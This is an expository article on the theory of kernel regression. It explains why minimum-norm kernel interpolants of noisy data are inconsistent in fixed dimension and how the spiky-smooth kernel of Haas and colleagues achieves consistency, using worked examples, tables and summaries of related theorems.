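# Spiky-smooth kernel interpolators: how they fit label noise without harm on average, and what that costs in robustness

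## Noisy data, kernel regression and overfitting without harm

A spiky-smooth kernel interpolator is a function that passes exactly through every point of a noisy data set but stays close to a smooth curve almost everywhere else. Very narrow spikes connect the curve to the data points. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) built estimators of this kind and proved that a method can reproduce the random errors in its training data and still predict new cases as well as a method that smooths those errors away. The result holds for inputs with any fixed number of coordinates, provided that the fitted function is steep enough near the data.

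### The regression problem

The data are n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each input xᵢ is a random point in d-dimensional space, and each label follows

yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + noise.

The regression function f* gives the true average label at each input. The label noise has mean zero and variance σ². For example, if someone reads a thermometer at random times of day, then d is 1, f* is the true temperature curve and the noise is the thermometer's error.

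An estimator f̂ is a guess at f* that depends only on the data. Its average risk is the expected squared difference E[(f̂(x) − f*(x))²] at a fresh input x from the same distribution as the training inputs. Many papers call this the excess risk, because the expected squared error in predicting a new noisy label is this quantity plus σ², which no method can remove. An estimator is consistent if its average risk goes to zero as n grows. Here d stays fixed while n grows.

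An interpolator satisfies f̂(xᵢ) = yᵢ at every training point, noise included. The simplest example predicts the label of the training point nearest to x. As data accumulate, that point moves closer to x and the true values at the two points converge, but the copied label still contains noise. The average risk therefore settles near σ² instead of falling to zero. Averaging over many neighbours would cancel the noise, but the result would no longer interpolate.

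An estimator can fit noisy labels exactly and still be consistent, because average risk is an average over inputs, and when the inputs have a continuous distribution, the n training inputs together have probability zero. If we take any consistent estimator and change only its value at each xᵢ to yᵢ, the result interpolates the data and has exactly the same average risk. But this function is discontinuous, and nobody would choose to fit it. The harder question is whether procedures used in practice, which return continuous functions, can interpolate with almost no increase in average risk.

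### Kernels, ridge regression and the minimum-norm interpolant

A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/γ), equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls to 1/e when they are a distance γ apart; γ is its width. The Gaussian kernel has the squared distance in the exponent. Weighted sums of kernels centred at various points, f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, zᵢ), together with their limits, make up the space of functions that belongs to the kernel. Each has a norm, given for such a sum by

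‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

The norm measures roughness: a function that swings quickly over distances much shorter than γ has a large one.

Kernel ridge regression picks the function that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + ρ‖f‖²,

where the penalty strength ρ sets the trade between fitting the labels and keeping the norm small. The minimiser has a closed form. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k(x, X) the row of kernel values between x and each training input, and y the column of labels. Then

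f̂(x) = k(x, X) (K + ρI)⁻¹ y.

(Some authors average the first term over n, which replaces ρ with ρn in the formula.) If ρ shrinks at a suitable rate as n grows, ridge regression with a Laplace or Gaussian kernel is consistent for a very wide range of data distributions, but it does not interpolate.

Letting ρ go to zero for a fixed data set gives the minimum-norm interpolant, also called ridgeless kernel regression. Among all functions in the kernel's space that pass through every label, it has the smallest norm, and its formula is

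f̂(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y,

with ‖f̂‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y. The interpolant deserves attention because training can arrive at it unaided. As Haas and colleagues show, gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps, starting from the zero function and running without a penalty, converges to it.

A two-point example shows what the penalty does. The points lie at 0 and 0.1 on a line, the Laplace kernel has width 1, and f* is zero everywhere, so the labels are pure noise. If the labels are +1 and −1, the interpolant has coefficients of about +10.5 and −10.5, and its squared norm is 21. If both labels are +1, the coefficients are about 0.52 and the squared norm is 1.05. The penalty is therefore twenty times as large when the neighbouring labels disagree.

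With ρ = 0.1, the ridge fit passes through ±0.49 when the labels disagree and through 0.95 when they agree, so the penalty halves the difference between the labels but barely changes their common part. Because noise differs between neighbours while the signal is nearly the same, ridge regression reduces the noise and keeps most of the signal. The interpolant reduces neither. With the labels +1 and −1, it still has the value 0.37 a full unit to the left of the pair, where the true function is zero. In a larger data set, the error from this pair would extend only as far as the next training point, where that point's noise would determine the error instead.

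### Sobolev norms

*Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (Rakhlin and Zhai, 2018) expresses the Laplace kernel's squared norm ‖f‖² in odd dimensions, up to constant factors, as a weighted sum of the integral of f² and the integrals of the squared derivatives of f up to order (d+1)/2. The derivative of order i has weight proportional to γ²ⁱ, so a wide kernel penalises steepness heavily, while a very narrow one penalises mainly the overall size of f.

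This is a Sobolev norm in all but the weights. The Sobolev norm of order s comes from adding up, over all partial derivatives of f of order at most s (f itself included), the integral of the square:

‖f‖² = Σ ∫ (Dᵅf(x))² dx, over all |α| ≤ s.

Sobolev spaces are also defined for fractional s. The Gaussian kernel's space is smaller than any of them, because every function in it has a finite Sobolev norm of every order.

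Because the norm is made of integrals, a bound on it need not bound the function at any single point. It does so only when s is greater than d/2. A bump of height 1 and small width w has derivatives of order s of size about w^(−s), on a region of volume about w^d. Its squared norm is therefore of order w^(d−2s), which grows as the bump narrows only if s is greater than d/2. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, prove a version of this bound for a larger family of norms.

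In three dimensions with s = 1, the squared norm of the bump is of order w, so making the bump ten times narrower makes its squared norm ten times smaller. A function can then take any value at a chosen point with a norm as close to zero as one likes, so "the smoothest function through the data" has no meaning under this norm. With s = 2 the squared norm is of order 1/w, so it grows as the bump narrows, and a bound on the norm also bounds the function's values. In the border case s = d/2, the norm of a plain bump stays constant as it narrows, but a bump with a slowly varying, logarithmic profile can still have a norm arbitrarily close to zero. So a Sobolev space is the space of some kernel exactly when s > d/2.

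That condition makes it harder to fit noise harmlessly. Under every kernel with a Sobolev norm, narrow spikes have a large norm, so the minimum-norm interpolant fits the noisy labels by spreading the change over a wider region.

### How harmless overfitting became a research question

Many deep neural networks reach zero training error on noisy labels and still predict well, although textbooks long taught that a model should not fit noisy training data perfectly. Kernel methods can do the same. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) reports experiments on synthetic data in which kernel classifiers fitted every label, including deliberately corrupted ones, and stayed within 5% of the best achievable accuracy. Regression is more demanding than classification because the predicted value itself must be accurate, not just on the right side of a threshold.

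Overfitting is benign if an estimator fits noisy labels and is still consistent. It is tempered if the test error stays bounded but does not fall to the optimum, as with the nearest-neighbour rule, and catastrophic if the error grows without limit.

The first full account of harmless overfitting concerned linear regression with more coefficients than data points. Infinitely many coefficient vectors then fit the labels exactly, and the minimum-norm rule picks the shortest. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) characterised the problems in which this choice predicts nearly as well as possible. The number of directions in parameter space that are unimportant for prediction must greatly exceed the number of data points. Roughly, the fit spreads the noise thinly over all those directions, and a new input has only small, unrelated components along them,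 so the errors nearly cancel.

Liang and Rakhlin found a related effect for kernels when d is comparable to n, where the curvature of the kernel and the geometry of high-dimensional data act like an implicit ridge penalty. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), which also studies this regime, replaces the usual Euclidean norm with others and shows that whether overfitting is harmless can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

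### Why fixed dimension is a separate case

The kernel results above let the dimension d grow with the sample size, and their mechanism depends on this growth. Random directions in high dimension are nearly at right angles to one another. *Random Point Sets on the Sphere* (Brauchart, Reznikov and colleagues, 2015) restates the precise result that the probability that the angle between two random points on a sphere differs from 90° by more than a given amount falls exponentially with d. Each training point is then far from all the others, so an interpolant can fit one noisy label with little effect on the rest.

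When the dimension d is fixed and the sample size n grows, every test input gets closer and closer neighbours with conflicting label noise, and the high-dimensional proofs no longer apply. Karhadkar and colleagues point out that almost all theorems on benign overfitting in neural networks need many more dimensions than data points, although data with a fixed number of features are often more realistic. In *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022) called it an open question whether popular methods such as kernel machines overfit benignly in fixed dimensions, and they showed that overfitting is not benign for a broad class of kernels.

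How tightly the points crowd depends on two distances. Consider n uniformly random points in a region of volume 1.

The spacing is the typical distance from a point to its nearest neighbour. Dividing the region into n equal cells gives each cell a volume of 1/n and a side of about n^(−1/d). Each cell contains one point on average, so neighbours lie about n^(−1/d) apart. *The Mean Distance to the n-th Neighbour in a Uniform Distribution* (Bhattacharyya and Chakrabarti, 2003) starts from this argument and derives the exact mean, which for large n is n^(−1/d) times a constant of 0.5 in one and two dimensions and 0.87 in ten. A few outliers do not account for this average. Rakhlin and Zhai prove that, for any fixed fraction below one, such as 90%, at least that fraction of the points have nearest-neighbour distances within constant factors of n^(−1/d), with probability close to one.

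The closest pair in the sample is much closer than that. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and a given pair lies within distance t with probability about V·t^d, where V is the volume of the d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The expected number of pairs within t is about n²·V·t^d/2. This number reaches 1 when t is of order n^(−2/d), so the closest pair is about that far apart. On the sphere, Brauchart and colleagues show that the mean closest distance, multiplied by n^(2/d), converges to an explicit constant. Haas and colleagues use only a lower bound on the closest distance. For any α > 0, the probability that some pair is closer than about n^(−(2+α)/d) vanishes as n grows.

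For n = 10,000 the formulas give these values, with edge effects left out:

| d | n^(−1/d) | Mean distance to nearest neighbour | n^(−2/d) | Mean distance of closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Among ten thousand points on a line, the closest pair is 5,000 times closer than typical neighbours, but in ten dimensions the ratio is only a little over 2. The points there are still sparse, and halving their spacing would take about 1,000 times as many. A theorem about fixed d and growing n holds in both cases, but at d = 10 the crowding it describes sets in very slowly.

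An interpolator's output has to change from one noisy label to the next within these distances. If each change happens in a region much narrower than the spacing, nearly all inputs are unaffected and the average risk may still go to zero. But almost every input is then close to a point where the estimate is wrong by the full size of the noise, and someone who can move the input slightly before the prediction can look for that point. The remaining questions are whether a kernel method can fit noise without harm on average, and how much harm the same fit does once inputs can be moved.

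## Why smooth kernel interpolators fail in fixed dimension

Under an ordinary kernel, the minimum-norm interpolant of noisy data has an average risk that stays above a positive constant however large n becomes. The fit has to pass through the noisy labels, and a fit of moderate norm cannot return to f* within a distance much smaller than the spacing between data points, n^(−1/d). Each region where the fit is wrong shrinks as n grows, but the number of regions grows just as fast, so their total volume does not shrink.

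### How the error adds up

Karhadkar and colleagues give the most direct proof. Their theorem covers a wide family of norms, but the steps are easiest to follow for a Sobolev norm of order s and a kernel of fixed width.

The proof first bounds how rough the interpolant can be. Suppose each training point has a bump of height yᵢ that ends halfway to the nearest neighbour. The bumps do not overlap, so their sum passes through every label. By the estimate in the previous section, a bump about as wide as the spacing has a squared norm of order n^(2s/d−1), so the n bumps together have a squared norm of order n^(2s/d). The minimum-norm interpolant cannot have a larger norm than this sum.

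With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, about 32% of labels lie more than σ away from f*. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a fixed share of all n points have substantial label noise and no neighbour within a constant times n^(−1/d), although a few noisy points do have an unusually close neighbour.

At these points the fit is off by at least σ, and a Sobolev inequality limits how quickly that error can shrink nearby. If a function changes by h between xᵢ and a point at distance r, its squared norm over the ball of radius 2r around xᵢ is at least a constant times h²·r^(d−2s). Halving the error within a distance r = a·n^(−1/d), for some small number a, means taking h = σ/2, which requires a squared norm of order σ²·a^(−(2s−d))·n^(2s/d−1). The total squared norm of n^(2s/d) also averages n^(2s/d−1) per point, so the comparison depends on a but not on n. Since 2s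 is greater than d, the required norm rises as a falls. For a small enough a, the total norm allows the error to halve this quickly at no more than half of the noisy points. Around the others, the fit stays wrong by about σ/2 or more throughout a ball of radius a·n^(−1/d), because f* barely changes over so short a distance.

Each of these balls has a volume of order 1/n, and there are order n of them, so their total volume does not vanish as n grows. In two dimensions, suppose the fit is wrong around half the points, out to one fifth of the spacing between points. With 10,000 points on a unit square, the radius is 0.002 and the 5,000 discs cover 6.3% of the square. With a million points, the radius is 0.0002 and the 500,000 discs still cover 6.3%. If the error on the discs is σ/2, the discs alone add 0.016σ² to the average risk at either sample size.

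The argument depends on limiting the norm. Karhadkar and colleagues also show that for interpolators whose norm is up to C times the minimum, the lower bound on the risk falls to a constant times C^(−2d/(2s−d)). For the Laplace kernel in three dimensions, where s = 2, the exponent is −6, so allowing a norm ten times the minimum lowers the bound by a factor of a million. If C grows with n, the bound goes to zero.

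### Very narrow kernels

Practitioners usually choose the kernel's width from the data. Rakhlin and Zhai proved that, for the Laplace kernel, shrinking the width does not solve the problem, even though a narrower kernel penalises steepness less. The ball argument still works as long as the width γ is at least some fixed multiple of the spacing, though the argument's constant depends on that multiple.

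When γ is much smaller than the spacing, the interpolant has a narrow bump at each training point and is close to zero everywhere else. It fits the noise within a tiny volume, but it also misses f*. Rakhlin and Zhai show that when γ is below a certain multiple of the spacing, the integral of f̂² is at most two thirds of the integral of f*². The integrated squared error is therefore at least (1 − √(2/3))², or about 3%, of the integral of f*², regardless of the noise variance. This range of γ overlaps the range covered by the bound for larger γ, and each bound holds for all widths in its range at once, so choosing γ after seeing the data cannot help.

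This half of the proof assumes that f* is nonzero somewhere. If f* were zero everywhere, hats that shrink faster than the spacing between data points would form a consistent interpolator. Narrow kernels therefore handle pure noise well but lose the signal, and kernels wide enough to keep the signal also spread the noise. This is why the consistent construction of Haas and colleagues adds a narrow kernel to a wide one.

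### From the Laplace kernel to general smoothness

Rakhlin and Zhai's theorem holds for odd d, where the Laplace kernel's norm involves only derivatives of whole-number order. They regarded the restriction to odd d as a technical convenience. Some of their estimates of inverse distances also divide by d − 1 and d − 2, so they require d ≥ 3.

Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, removed the restriction to odd d and extended the result to every order s between d/2 and 3d/4, including fractional orders. The Laplace kernel has order s = (d+1)/2, which falls in this range when d is greater than 2.

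Buchholz used eigenvalues instead of explicit bumps. The interpolant of pure noise has an expected squared norm of σ² times the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K, so the norm is moderate if few eigenvalues are very small. Approximation theory gives a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue when all points are at least a distance δ apart. Random points always include some close pairs, but if we delete a small fraction κ of the points, the rest can be at least a constant times (κ/n)^(1/d) apart. The largest (1−κ)n eigenvalues of the full matrix are no smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of the reduced one, so varying κ gives lower bounds on nearly all the eigenvalues.

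The upper limit on s comes from close pairs of points. A point whose nearest neighbour is at distance δ adds about δ^(d−2s) to the squared norm, and the probability of a neighbour within t is about n·t^d. The contribution of a point therefore has a finite mean only if s is below d, and a finite variance only if s is below 3d/4, which is also the limit in the theorems of Buchholz and of Karhadkar and colleagues.

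The difficulty becomes more serious at s = d. The closest pair of sample points is about n^(−2/d) apart and adds n^(4s/d−2) to the squared norm. Once s is greater than d, this exceeds the n^(2s/d) that all the typical points add together, so the norm no longer usefully limits how quickly the fit can recover elsewhere. Buchholz expected that the proof could reach s < d, noted that it does not extend beyond, and conjectured that interpolation with smoother kernels is inconsistent too.

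Two other papers avoid the limit on s in different ways. Beaglehole and colleagues put the inputs on a regular grid, where no two points are unusually close. They proved that interpolation is inconsistent for a class of translation-invariant kernels (those that depend only on the difference x − x′), for any non-zero regression function and any width, even one chosen from the data. Their result does not directly cover random inputs.

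Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, kept random inputs and accepted a weaker conclusion. They used the expansion k(x, x′) = Σ μᵢeᵢ(x)eᵢ(x′), in which the eᵢ are orthogonal functions and the eigenvalues μᵢ fall towards zero. For a Sobolev kernel of order s, μᵢ falls like i^(−2s/d). Write λ = ρ/n for the ridge penalty per data point. The ridge fit mostly takes from the data those components whose eigenvalue exceeds λ, which number about λ^(−d/(2s)), and each contributes about σ²/n of error from noise. The noise error is therefore about

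σ²·λ^(−d/(2s))/n.

At λ = n^(−2s/d) this would equal σ². Li and colleagues proved the formula only for slightly larger penalties, but the interpolant (λ = 0) has at least as much noise error as any ridge fit. Its expected average risk is therefore at least cσ²·n^(−ε) for every ε > 0 once n is large enough.

This bound rules out a rate such as n^(−0.01) but not a risk that falls like 1/log n, and Li and colleagues state that their theorem does not imply inconsistency. However, *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) shows that minimum-norm interpolation is always inconsistent in a slightly stronger norm than the average squared error.

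### Fits that overfit without interpolating

Training by gradient descent comes close to the labels but in finite time does not reach them exactly, so a theorem about exact interpolants leaves most real fits out. Haas and colleagues extended the result to all functions that overfit by a constant fraction. In their Theorem 1, the kernel's space is a Sobolev space of order s between d/2 and 3d/4, the noise is Gaussian, and f* is smooth and not identically zero. Take any function f in the kernel's space that meets two conditions:

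(O) (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ (1 − c_fit)·σ², for a fixed c_fit between 0 and 1;

(N) ‖f‖ ≤ C_norm·‖f_min‖, where f_min is the minimum-norm interpolant and C_norm is fixed.

Then there is a constant c > 0, independent of n, such that f has an average risk of at least cσ². For large n, this bound holds with probability 1 − O(1/n) for all such functions at once.

Condition (O) defines overfitting. The true function f* has training error of about σ², so a function with training error clearly below σ² has fitted some of the noise. Without (O) the theorem would be false, because kernel ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty satisfies the other conditions and is consistent at the best possible rate.

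Under (O), an estimator does not have to pass through any label, so the proof must show that it differs from f* at many points. Haas and colleagues use the fact that a small fraction of the points accounts for only a small share of the total squared noise. For Gaussian noise, the largest 1% of the errors account for only about 8.5% of the sum of squares, so a function that agrees with f* at the other 99% of the points can lower the training error by at most about 8.5%. An estimator whose training error is 10% below σ² must therefore differ from f* at more than 1% of the points. The ball argument then applies as before.

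Condition (N) supplies the limit on the norm. It too is necessary, since the spiky-smooth interpolants satisfy (O), violate (N) and are consistent.

Whether a particular method satisfies (N) might seem hard to check, but their Proposition 2 settles it for the most common ones. Consider gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, started from the zero function and run for a time t with penalty λ. In the direction of an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue m, the fit has the coefficient

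(1 − e^(−2t(m/n + λ))) / (m + nλ)

times the component of the labels in that direction. The interpolant has 1/m instead, which is never smaller. The norm of the fit is therefore at most the norm of the interpolant at every t and every λ, and (N) holds with C_norm = 1. Haas and colleagues prove the same for ordinary gradient descent. Stopping early or adding a small penalty rescues these methods only if the training error does not fall below σ² by a constant fraction.

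### Wide ReLU networks

These results extend to some neural networks through the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For an infinitely wide network with suitably scaled weights, training by gradient flow amounts to kernel regression with the NTK. If only the last layer is trained, the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel replaces the NTK. For networks with the ReLU activation max(x, 0) and inputs on a sphere, the reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of both kernels are typically Sobolev spaces.

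Haas and colleagues use this in Theorem 4 to show that overfitting with these kernels is inconsistent if the estimator satisfies (O) with at least some fixed probability. The inputs lie on part of the d-dimensional sphere in a space of d + 1 coordinates. The theorem covers the NTK of fully connected ReLU networks with two or more layers for d ≥ 2, with biases that start at zero. It also covers the NNGP kernel of networks with three or more layers for d ≥ 6, without biases.

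Li and colleagues also apply their bound to two-layer ReLU networks whose weights are paired so that the initial output is zero. They show that a sufficiently wide network of this kind, trained to the end, generalises as poorly as the NTK interpolant. The network results in both papers apply only when the network is wide enough for the kernel to remain a good description throughout training, so they don't cover networks whose features change substantially. Haas and colleagues leave those networks to future work.

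Their Theorem 6 gives up some strength to gain range. It covers kernels on the whole sphere that depend only on the inner product of the two inputs, with a Sobolev space of any order s > d/2, so it includes the ReLU kernels in every dimension. For every constant C there is a c > 0 such that the expected average risk is at least cσ² whenever

t > n^(2s/d)/C and λ < C·n^(−2s/d).

The proof bounds the risk from below by an average over the n eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. This gives a bound on the expected risk, but not a high-probability bound. The theorem also covers only gradient flow and ridge fits, whereas Theorem 1 covers any function that meets its two conditions.

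The thresholds follow from the n-th eigenvalue of a Sobolev kernel, which is of order n^(−2s/d). A penalty below this level barely suppresses any of the n components that the data can determine. Gradient flow takes time of order 1/μ to fit a component with eigenvalue μ, so it takes time of order n^(2s/d) to fit the n-th component. With s = 2, d = 3 and n = 10,000, n^(2s/d) is about 215,000.

Haas and colleagues think the penalty threshold is tight, because larger penalties give consistency for comparable kernels on ordinary space. The transition to consistency is gradual. With s = 2 and d = 3, a penalty of 100 times n^(−4/3) reduces the value of the noise formula above from σ² to about 0.03σ². The fit remains inconsistent for any fixed multiple of n^(−4/3), but the remaining error can be small.

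| Result | Estimator and kernel | Inputs and noise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhlin and Zhai | Interpolant, Laplace kernel, any width, odd d | Random in a ball, noise ±1 | Risk above a constant with probability 1 − O(1/√n) |
| Buchholz | Interpolant, order s in (d/2, 3d/4), any width below 1 | Random, Gaussian noise | Risk above a constant with probability 1 − O(1/n) |
| Beaglehole and colleagues | Interpolant, translation-invariant kernels, any width | Regular grid | No convergence to f* |
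| Li and colleagues | Interpolant, eigenvalues that fall like a power of i, including the ReLU NTK on spheres | Random, noise variance at least σ² | Risk falls more slowly than any power of 1/n |
| Haas and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Any function satisfying (O) and (N), order s in (d/2, 3d/4) | Random, Gaussian noise | Risk at least cσ² with probability 1 − O(1/n) |
| Haas and colleagues, Theorem 6 | Gradient flow and ridge fits within the stated ranges, any s > d/2 | Random on a sphere, noise variance at least σ² | Expected risk at least cσ² |
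| Karhadkar and colleagues | Interpolants with a norm within a constant factor of the minimum | Random, noise level may vary with the input | Risk above a constant with high probability |

### Tempered and catastrophic overfitting

All these theorems give lower bounds, so they show that the average risk does not reach zero, but not whether it settles at a modest value or grows. Mallinar and colleagues addressed this in 2022 by distinguishing tempered from catastrophic overfitting. *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* (2023) uses the same definitions as the previous section, where overfitting is tempered if the risk stays bounded and catastrophic if it grows without limit. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) reserves "tempered" for a risk that is worse than optimal but still better than a random guess, so under its definition a bounded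 risk can also be catastrophic.

Tempered overfitting may be acceptable in practice. If the excess error is proportional to σ² and the noise is small, the predictions are still good even though the method is inconsistent.

How fast a kernel's eigenvalues fall largely determines whether overfitting is tempered or catastrophic. *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* finds that when the eigenvalues fall like i^(−1−a), with a small and positive, interpolation is "nearly tempered". The error in recovering f* goes to zero, and the error from noise cannot grow quickly. For the Laplace kernel in dimension d, a is 1/d.

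In *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024), the Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues decay exponentially, overfits catastrophically, while the Laplace kernel, whose eigenvalues decay polynomially, does not. To make calculations of overfitting possible, some papers replace the kernel's eigenfunctions with independent Gaussian variables. *Generalization in Kernel Regression Under Realistic Assumptions* warns that upper bounds obtained this way may be too optimistic for common kernels in fixed dimension.

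The two-point example from the previous section, with labels +1 and −1, shows why the Gaussian kernel does worse. The Laplace interpolant stays between −1 and +1. The Gaussian interpolant's coefficients are almost ten times as large, and it reaches 8.6 at 0.7 to the left of the pair, although both labels have size 1 and f* is zero. Functions in the Gaussian kernel's space are so smooth that a steep slope between two close points continues well beyond them. More data would constrain the function there, but each new label would also be noisy.

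A narrower width limits this overshoot, but Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024) conclude in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression* that the Gaussian interpolant is never consistent in fixed dimension, even when the width varies with n or is tuned. At least when the noise is large enough, it is also always worse than the null predictor, which ignores the data and predicts zero. With a very narrow width, the interpolant is almost the null predictor itself, since it is close to zero away from the data. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* classes this overfitting as catastrophic, although the risk stays bounded when the width is very narrow.

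### What the theorems assume about the data and the dimension

Most of the theorems for random inputs require a density between two positive constants on a bounded region. The lower limit ensures that a ball of volume 1/n has probability at least a constant times 1/n, so the sum of these probabilities over n balls cannot vanish. The upper limit keeps the points from crowding together so much that the norm of the interpolant can no longer be bounded. Densities with sharp peaks or empty gaps violate these limits.

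The assumptions about noise are mild by comparison. Rakhlin and Zhai use noise of ±1 for brevity, and Buchholz uses Gaussian noise of constant variance. Karhadkar and colleagues let the noise level vary with the input. They require only that extreme labels are rare and that, at every input, a label has at least some fixed probability of being a clearly bad prediction. All three papers also need f* to be smooth, as does Theorem 1 of Haas and colleagues. The bound of Li and colleagues and Theorem 6 of Haas and colleagues don't need f* to be smooth, because they come from the noise alone.

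The theorems prove that a positive constant c exists for each fixed d, but they do not give its value or the sample size from which the bound holds. Haas and colleagues say that their proof does not easily yield the dependence on d, and they cite work arguing that c falls as d rises for particular sequences of kernels. With ten features and 10,000 points, the guaranteed minimum risk could therefore be a large share of σ² or a negligible one.

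Results for growing d apply to a different limit, so they do not fill this gap. *The phase diagram of kernel interpolation in large dimensions* (2024) finds that when n and d grow together, interpolation can be optimal, suboptimal or inconsistent, depending on how fast n grows relative to d and on how smooth f* is. Medvedev and colleagues found a case where the Gaussian kernel overfits benignly while d grows more slowly than any power of n.

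## The spiky-smooth kernel: a smooth fit plus narrow spikes

Haas and colleagues add a wide kernel, which keeps the signal, to a narrow one, which confines the noise. Their spiky-smooth kernel is

k(x, x′) = k_smooth(x, x′) + ρ·k_spike(x, x′),

where k_smooth is an ordinary kernel, such as a Laplace kernel of width 1, and k_spike is a kernel of very small width γ that equals 1 when the two inputs coincide. The estimator is the minimum-norm interpolant of this sum. It has no ridge penalty, but the coefficient ρ does the work of one, which is why Haas and colleagues call it "quasi-regularization".

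In high dimension, the minimum-norm interpolant of an ordinary kernel can split by itself into a smooth part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise. Following this example, Haas and colleagues built a kernel that produces the same split in any fixed dimension.

### From interpolation to ridge regression

Let K_smooth and K_spike be the n × n matrices of the two kernels' values between training inputs. The interpolant is f̂(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with weights

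a = (K_smooth + ρK_spike)⁻¹ y.

K_spike has ones on its diagonal. Every other entry is the height of a spike at the distance between two different training points. If γ is far smaller than the distance between the closest two points, all these entries are practically zero, and K_spike is practically the identity matrix I. Then

a ≈ (K_smooth + ρI)⁻¹ y,

and these are the weights of kernel ridge regression with the smooth kernel and penalty strength ρ. The prediction at x is

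f̂(x) = Σ aᵢ k_smooth(x, xᵢ) + Σ ρaᵢ k_spike(x, xᵢ).

The sum over k_smooth is the ridge fit. The sum over k_spike puts a spike of height ρaᵢ on each training point, and multiplying out (K_smooth + ρI)a = y gives that height:

ρaᵢ = yᵢ − f_ridge(xᵢ).

This is the ridge residual, the label minus the ridge fit's prediction. The interpolant is therefore the ridge fit plus a spike at each training point, with height equal to the residual there.

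Gaussian process researchers know a version of this identity in which the spike has zero width. In *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) describe ridge regression as interpolation with a "regularized" kernel, which is the original kernel plus the noise covariance. For independent noise, the added term is a constant when x = x′ and zero otherwise. The interpolant equals the ridge fit everywhere except at the training points, where it jumps to the labels. Haas and colleagues point out that this discontinuous version is already consistent if no single input has positive probability. They give the spike a positive width because they need a continuous kernel to extend the idea to neural networks. They also note that Beaglehole and colleagues proposed a special case of the same kernel at about the same time, also to imitate ridge regression,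 but without quantitative results.

### Two and three points by hand

Take the earlier example with points at 0 and 0.1, labels +1 and −1, a Laplace kernel of width 1 as the smooth part, and f* = 0. If the spike is also a Laplace kernel, with ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, its value at distance 0.1 is e^(−10), or about 0.000045, so K_spike is the identity to four decimal places. The weights are +5.12 and −5.12, the same as for ridge regression with ρ = 0.1. The ridge fit passes through ±0.49 at the two points, and the spikes have heights ±0.51.

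A wider spike makes the approximation worse:

| Spike width γ | Smooth part at 0 | Spike part at 0 | Interpolant at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

With γ = 1, the two kernels are the same and their sum is 1.1 times the ordinary Laplace kernel, so the result is the ordinary interpolant. As γ shrinks, the spikes fit more of the disagreement between the labels, and the error at −1 falls by half, levelling off at 0.18, which is the error of the ridge fit itself. Only a larger ρ or more data would reduce that error.

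Suppose the points are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, f* equals 1 everywhere, and the labels are 1, 2 and 1, so only the middle label is wrong. With the same smooth kernel and ρ = 0.1, the weights are −1.50, 4.29 and −1.50. At the three points, the ridge fit equals 1.15, 1.57 and 1.15, and the spikes add −0.15, +0.43 and −0.15 to match the labels.

The spike heights differ from the noise, which is 0, 1 and 0, because the ridge fit absorbs part of the middle label's error. This also raises the fit at the two neighbouring points, so their spikes point downwards to reach labels that were correct. Ridge regression cannot separate signal from noise well with only three points, but with many points and a suitable penalty, the ridge fit approaches f* and the residuals approach the noise.

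Haas and colleagues plot a similar case with 15 random points on a circle, where f* is the first coordinate and the noise has variance 0.25. The Laplace interpolant bends towards each noisy label over a wide stretch of the circle, while the spiky-smooth interpolant follows the true curve closely between thin spikes. The plot illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it, since it shows only one sample.

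### The consistency theorem

Theorem 8 of Haas and colleagues turns this picture into a limit statement. It is easiest to read with λ = ρ/n for the penalty per data point, as in the previous section. The conditions are:

- The smooth kernel is universal, which means that functions in its space can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Laplace and Gaussian kernels are universal.
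- λ_n → 0 and nλ_n⁴ → ∞ as n grows.
- The spike is a Laplace kernel whose width satisfies γ_n ≤ n^(−(2+α)/d) / ((9/4 + α/2)·ln n) for some α > 0.

If, in addition, the labels have a finite second moment and the inputs do not cluster too strongly, the minimum-norm interpolant of the spiky-smooth kernel is consistent.

The conditions on λ_n come from ridge regression. A fixed penalty would keep pulling the fit away from f* however much data there was, so λ_n has to go to zero. If it went to zero too quickly, the ridge fit would follow the noise, and the condition nλ_n⁴ → ∞ prevents this. The choice λ_n = n^(−1/5) satisfies both conditions, but n^(−1/4) fails the second. Haas and colleagues take both from a general theorem by Steinwart. Its conditions are strict because they cover every universal kernel, and much smaller penalties also work for particular kernels.

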